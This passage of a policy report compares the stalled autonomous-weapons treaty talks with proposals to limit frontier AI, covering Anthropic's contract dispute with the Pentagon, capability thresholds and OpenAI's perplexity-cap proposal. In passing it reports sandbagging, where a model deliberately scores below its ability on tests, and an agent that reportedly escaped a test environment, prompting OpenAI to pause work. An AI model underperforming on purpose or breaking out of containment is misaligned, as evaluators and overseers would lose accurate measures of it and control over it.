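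Campaigners reply that the opponents worked to keep the subject in the CCW. Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2024 that a small number of "militarised states clinging to this forum" had worked hard to weaken that year's General Assembly resolution. It did not name them. The resolution set up informal talks in New York, open to countries outside the convention, but left any formal work on an instrument in Geneva. If the campaign's account is right, these states were deliberately using the consensus rule to hold off a treaty. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, says more generally that a forum in which anyone can withhold agreement is "vulnerable to strategic exploitation".

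### Telling the effect from the intention

Because of the delay, no new rule constrained these weapons while armies began to rely on them. It is less clear that the delay made autonomous attacks normal. Even the activists in the Associated Press report said that drones had struck independently only in select instances, with no widespread rollout.

The fact that someone benefited from the delay is also poor evidence that they intended it, because many people would have gained from slow talks whether or not they had caused them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had a simpler explanation for the thirteen years of talks, which ABC News quoted: "diplomats are very slow".

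Better evidence of deliberate delay would be opponents of a treaty changing their argument from "too early" to "too late". Russia did argue in 2017 that it was too early. In the published accounts of the November 2026 conference, however, it is the supporters of a treaty who say it is late. Brazil's delegate said that the weapons were already in use and that states were "late in developing these norms". Opponents still said that existing law was sufficient, an argument that does not depend on whether the weapons are in use. The closest example of an argument based on existing use is the praise for older systems that Bode heard from delegates before AI-guided drones were common.

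The grades below use the same scale as the table on Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh.

| State | What best explains its conduct | Did it delay so that use would become normal? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Deliberate obstruction, partly over Ukraine and partly to avoid any limit during the war | Possible: it stalled on purpose, but its motive is unknown |
| United States | A lasting preference for nonbinding rules, combined with a hedge | Possible: it asked for five years without a clear need for them, but accepted two |
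| China | A hedge, through a definition that covers almost nothing | Not shown: there is little sign that it prolonged the talks |
| India | A hedge by a country that fears falling behind | Not shown |
| Israel | Real disagreement, and protection of weapons it already sells | Not shown |

This report does not rate deliberate delay as "probable" for any state, largely because the best evidence would be in papers that governments keep secret. A diplomatic instruction to stall until the weapons were established would settle the matter for that country, and a former negotiator's testimony might. Russia's procedural objections have made such evidence harder to find by pushing much of the bargaining into closed meetings, which have no public transcript of who asked for what.

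## What the case implies about when to limit frontier AI

A technology can become hard to limit even if nobody delays the rules on purpose. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge explained that governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they can't yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

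Autonomous weapons fit only the second half of Collingridge's dilemma well, that a technology is hard to limit once it is in wide use. Ukraine would now struggle to give up terminal guidance. But the main obstacle in the early years of the talks was that governments wanted different things, not that they knew too little. Delegates in 2013 could already imagine a drone that mistakes a civilian van for an army truck. Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices whose mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to correct, which does not mean limiting every technology early.

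Some people nevertheless take the weapons talks as a guide to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, made this case in a 2020 essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He argued that these weapons were an early test of whether governments could govern AI, and that the outcome would set a precedent. If he was right, the precedent so far is that governments have talked for thirteen years without agreeing on a treaty.

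### The argument for acting early

The case for limiting frontier AI soon can be put in four steps:

1. Once people use a technology, some of them gain from it and will defend it against limits.
2. Frontier AI is spreading faster than autonomous weapons did.
3. Limits that governments agree before people rely on a technology are easier to get, and last longer, than later ones.
4. So governments should limit frontier AI before people rely on it.

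AI companies defend their products. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI executives lobbying through Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes industry-friendly policies, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a major donor. Brockman also co-wrote OpenAI's November 2026 proposal to limit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since limiting a model that nobody has built costs its future maker much less than limiting one with paying customers. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI already wanted AI of that day's ability to spread widely with little new regulation, and treated superintelligence as a different problem.

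But a technology can gain defenders before anyone uses it. The United States preferred nonbinding rules on autonomous weapons before it had spent much on them, apparently because officials expected the weapons to be valuable. Companies and governments already expect enormous gains from frontier AI, so in that sense it is late to limit even systems that do not exist yet.

The claim about speed is right if it refers to the number of users. Israel has sold the Harpy since the 1990s, but armies did not use AI-guided drones in large numbers until 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within four years more than a billion people were using AI. The models are also improving faster, according to the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

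Counting users is a poor way to measure reliance, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes counts as a user but could stop tomorrow. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will take decades to change important work, because organisations have to reorganise around it and fields where errors are dangerous adopt it slowly. If they are right, governments have more time than the user counts suggest. The major advances of 2026 do not refute this argument, which is about how fast organisations adopt new abilities, not how fast AI gains them.

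The third step is the weakest. Earlier weapons treaties do not show that early limits last longer, and a weapon's military value seems to have mattered more than timing. In 2026, a dispute involving both frontier AI and autonomous weapons tested an early limit more directly.

### Anthropic's contract and the Pentagon

Anthropic set the limit in its contract with the US Defense Department, which bought its Claude models on condition that it not use them in certain ways. The best public record of what followed is the federal appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length.

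According to the opinion, Anthropic loosened its terms for national-security customers but still barred two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to include the term "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

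The reasons came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Besides the refusal, Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" (weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves). He also said an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote kill switch.

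On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. A 2018 procurement law lets the Department exclude a product if someone could "manipulate" it to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is needed. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", and they found that the Department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not to punish its views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, makes a similar complaint and stresses the uncertainty for other contractors.

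The case is still being litigated, and the designation remains in effect in the meantime. A federal court in California had set aside a separate designation, made under a narrower law, on 27 August, and the appeals court left that ruling in place. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge. The company argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials then urged the court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government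 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon wanted freedom to make any lawful use of Claude, and American policy treats some autonomous weapons as lawful. None of this establishes that the Pentagon planned to let Claude fire weapons. But the dispute does show that an early limit may achieve little if only one supplier imposes it. Anthropic wrote its limit before the break and kept to it under heavy pressure, and the Pentagon looked for other suppliers. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

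The switch also shows roughly how much the Department relied on frontier AI. The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's deadline, reportedly with Claude built into the Maven targeting system, so the Department apparently depended on the model in the same week it declared the company a risk. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, and Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on 11 September officials still expected to need until October to move all classified work to other models. Seven months is quick for replacing part of a military computer system, which suggests that the Department relied heavily on frontier AI but not on any one company's model. If every leading developer had kept the same two restrictions, the Department would have had to accept them, build its own model or compel the companies by law.

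### How frontier AI differs from these weapons

A shared limit is more feasible for frontier AI than for drones because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they need huge data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors could find and count these buildings much more easily than a software module the size of a bar of soap. Developers also keep more control after a sale. The court noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Department cannot use AI "trapped in amber". This reliance on the developer is inconvenient for the military, but it would help anyone enforcing a limit.

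The people who build the models are also unusually open to limits. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield studied protests by AI researchers and employees, including their campaigns on autonomous weapons, and attributed part of these workers' influence to their scarce skills. That influence may shrink if AI does more of their work.

The number of developers may not stay small either. OpenAI has warned that models from around the world, including open ones that anybody can download, will increasingly approach today's frontier. A limit that depends on a few huge data centres could then slow the newest models, but it would do little to restrict abilities that were new a year or two earlier.

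Commercial use makes frontier AI harder to limit than autonomous weapons, because a ban on a general-purpose model would take a tool away from doctors, programmers and students, while a weapons ban mostly affects armies. The harm is also harder to picture, because calling a model "too capable" doesn't identify a specific danger, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons could describe a machine that hunts people.

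For reasons like these, some scholars think weapons are the wrong comparison for AI. Michael Horowitz, who later led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomy directive, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity than like a weapon. Countries do not negotiate arms-control treaties on electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and would rather make society more resilient to misuse.

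This is a strong objection to treating frontier AI as one thing to ban or allow, but a much weaker objection to limiting one ability or one use. Governments restrict electric fences, for example, without restricting electricity in general. The weapons talks also provide evidence for narrower limits, since a ban on owning autonomous weapons now looks far harder to achieve than a ban on letting them attack people.

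### Agreeing on a limit now and applying it later

Early rules can also lock in the wrong definition, as the gas declaration of 1899 did by leaving out cylinders. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a milder example. It treats a model as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have since learned to get more ability out of each operation, so the threshold now covers different models from those the drafters had in mind. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold, which is the kind of easy correction that Collingridge recommended.

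Supporters of early limits reply that governments can settle the principle now and use measured capability to decide when it applies. Several companies already have rules of this type. As the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the method, a developer first names an ability that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Testers then ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without. If the model raises their success rate too far, it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's framework has two such levels, "High" for a model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for one that could open entirely new routes.

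Basing the rule on what a model can do, not on how engineers built it, answers much of the objection about definitions. States made the same choice in Geneva when they defined an autonomous weapon by what it "is capable of" doing. The parties also commit before they know who will reach the threshold first. If the dangerous ability never appears, the limit restricts no one.

However, the tests themselves become less useful as models approach the highest possible score. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge from 2020, the best score was 43.9 percent when the test came out, 86.4 percent for GPT-4 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. If governments had agreed in 2020 to impose safeguards on any model that scored 95 percent, the threshold would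 have seemed sensibly far above 43.9 percent, but the safeguards would never have applied to any model, however capable.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the dangers it is still developing tests for.

The Pentagon's own directive shows another way a conditional limit can fail. By 2019, its senior reviews had not applied to any weapon. Perhaps no weapon met the criteria, but the officials who decided this worked for the department that wanted the weapons.

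### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI, through its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed an industry-wide limit triggered by AI capability (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November, Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman set out the principle in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

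The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four words, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would temporarily bar developers from going below a set value. Developers measure the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text.

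Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but they did not propose a number. They also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That seems too harsh for a first draft, and there is some evidence that OpenAI is acting in good faith. By its own account, it paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. But states in Geneva agreed on principles on autonomous weapons in 2019 and are still arguing over whether any rules will be binding.

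On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three faults with it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code. Companies could also game it easily, and a cap on it would push them to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

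In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as the best open models' scores, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that held under a cap, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, since developers would shift their efforts to whatever it left unrestricted. Ivanov is also unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

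So a limit on perplexity would slow AI down but not hold it at any level. It has the same gap as a drone rule that covers the airframe but not the targeting module. It may still be better than what governments use now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to counting computing power, because so much recent progress comes from using that power more efficiently. Regulators could combine a cap on perplexity with tests of the finished model, which would make both harder to evade.

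### The red lines call and its deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. More than 200 prominent people signed the call in September 2025, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several employees of leading AI companies.

The campaign's deadline gave governments about fifteen months, which is as long as Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says they need for a whole treaty. But the treaties she has in mind began with willing states and a weapon that everyone could recognise. By early December 2026, governments had announced no agreement on red lines for AI. They cannot agree in time on one that the campaign suggests, against weapons that kill without meaningful human control, because the Geneva talks on that subject have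 just been extended by two years.

A missed deadline is weak evidence that red lines are impossible, and some red lines are much more promising than others. Hardly any paying customers want a model that helps novices make biological weapons, so a rule against selling one would cost developers little. They could probably agree on it today, and they would gain nothing by waiting. The ban on blinding lasers was similar in this respect.

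A limit on AI that improves itself would be more like the submarine rules, because developers would have to give up a very large advantage to obey it. Kaplan wants above all to avoid self-improvement without human oversight, yet AI that can do AI research is about the most valuable thing a developer could own. The argument for acting early is most convincing here because no company has yet handed its research over to AI completely. In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, when the Geneva experts may still be working on their rules for weapons. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki have since written that AI may by then do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside people, and they called for an international body that could slow development if necessary.
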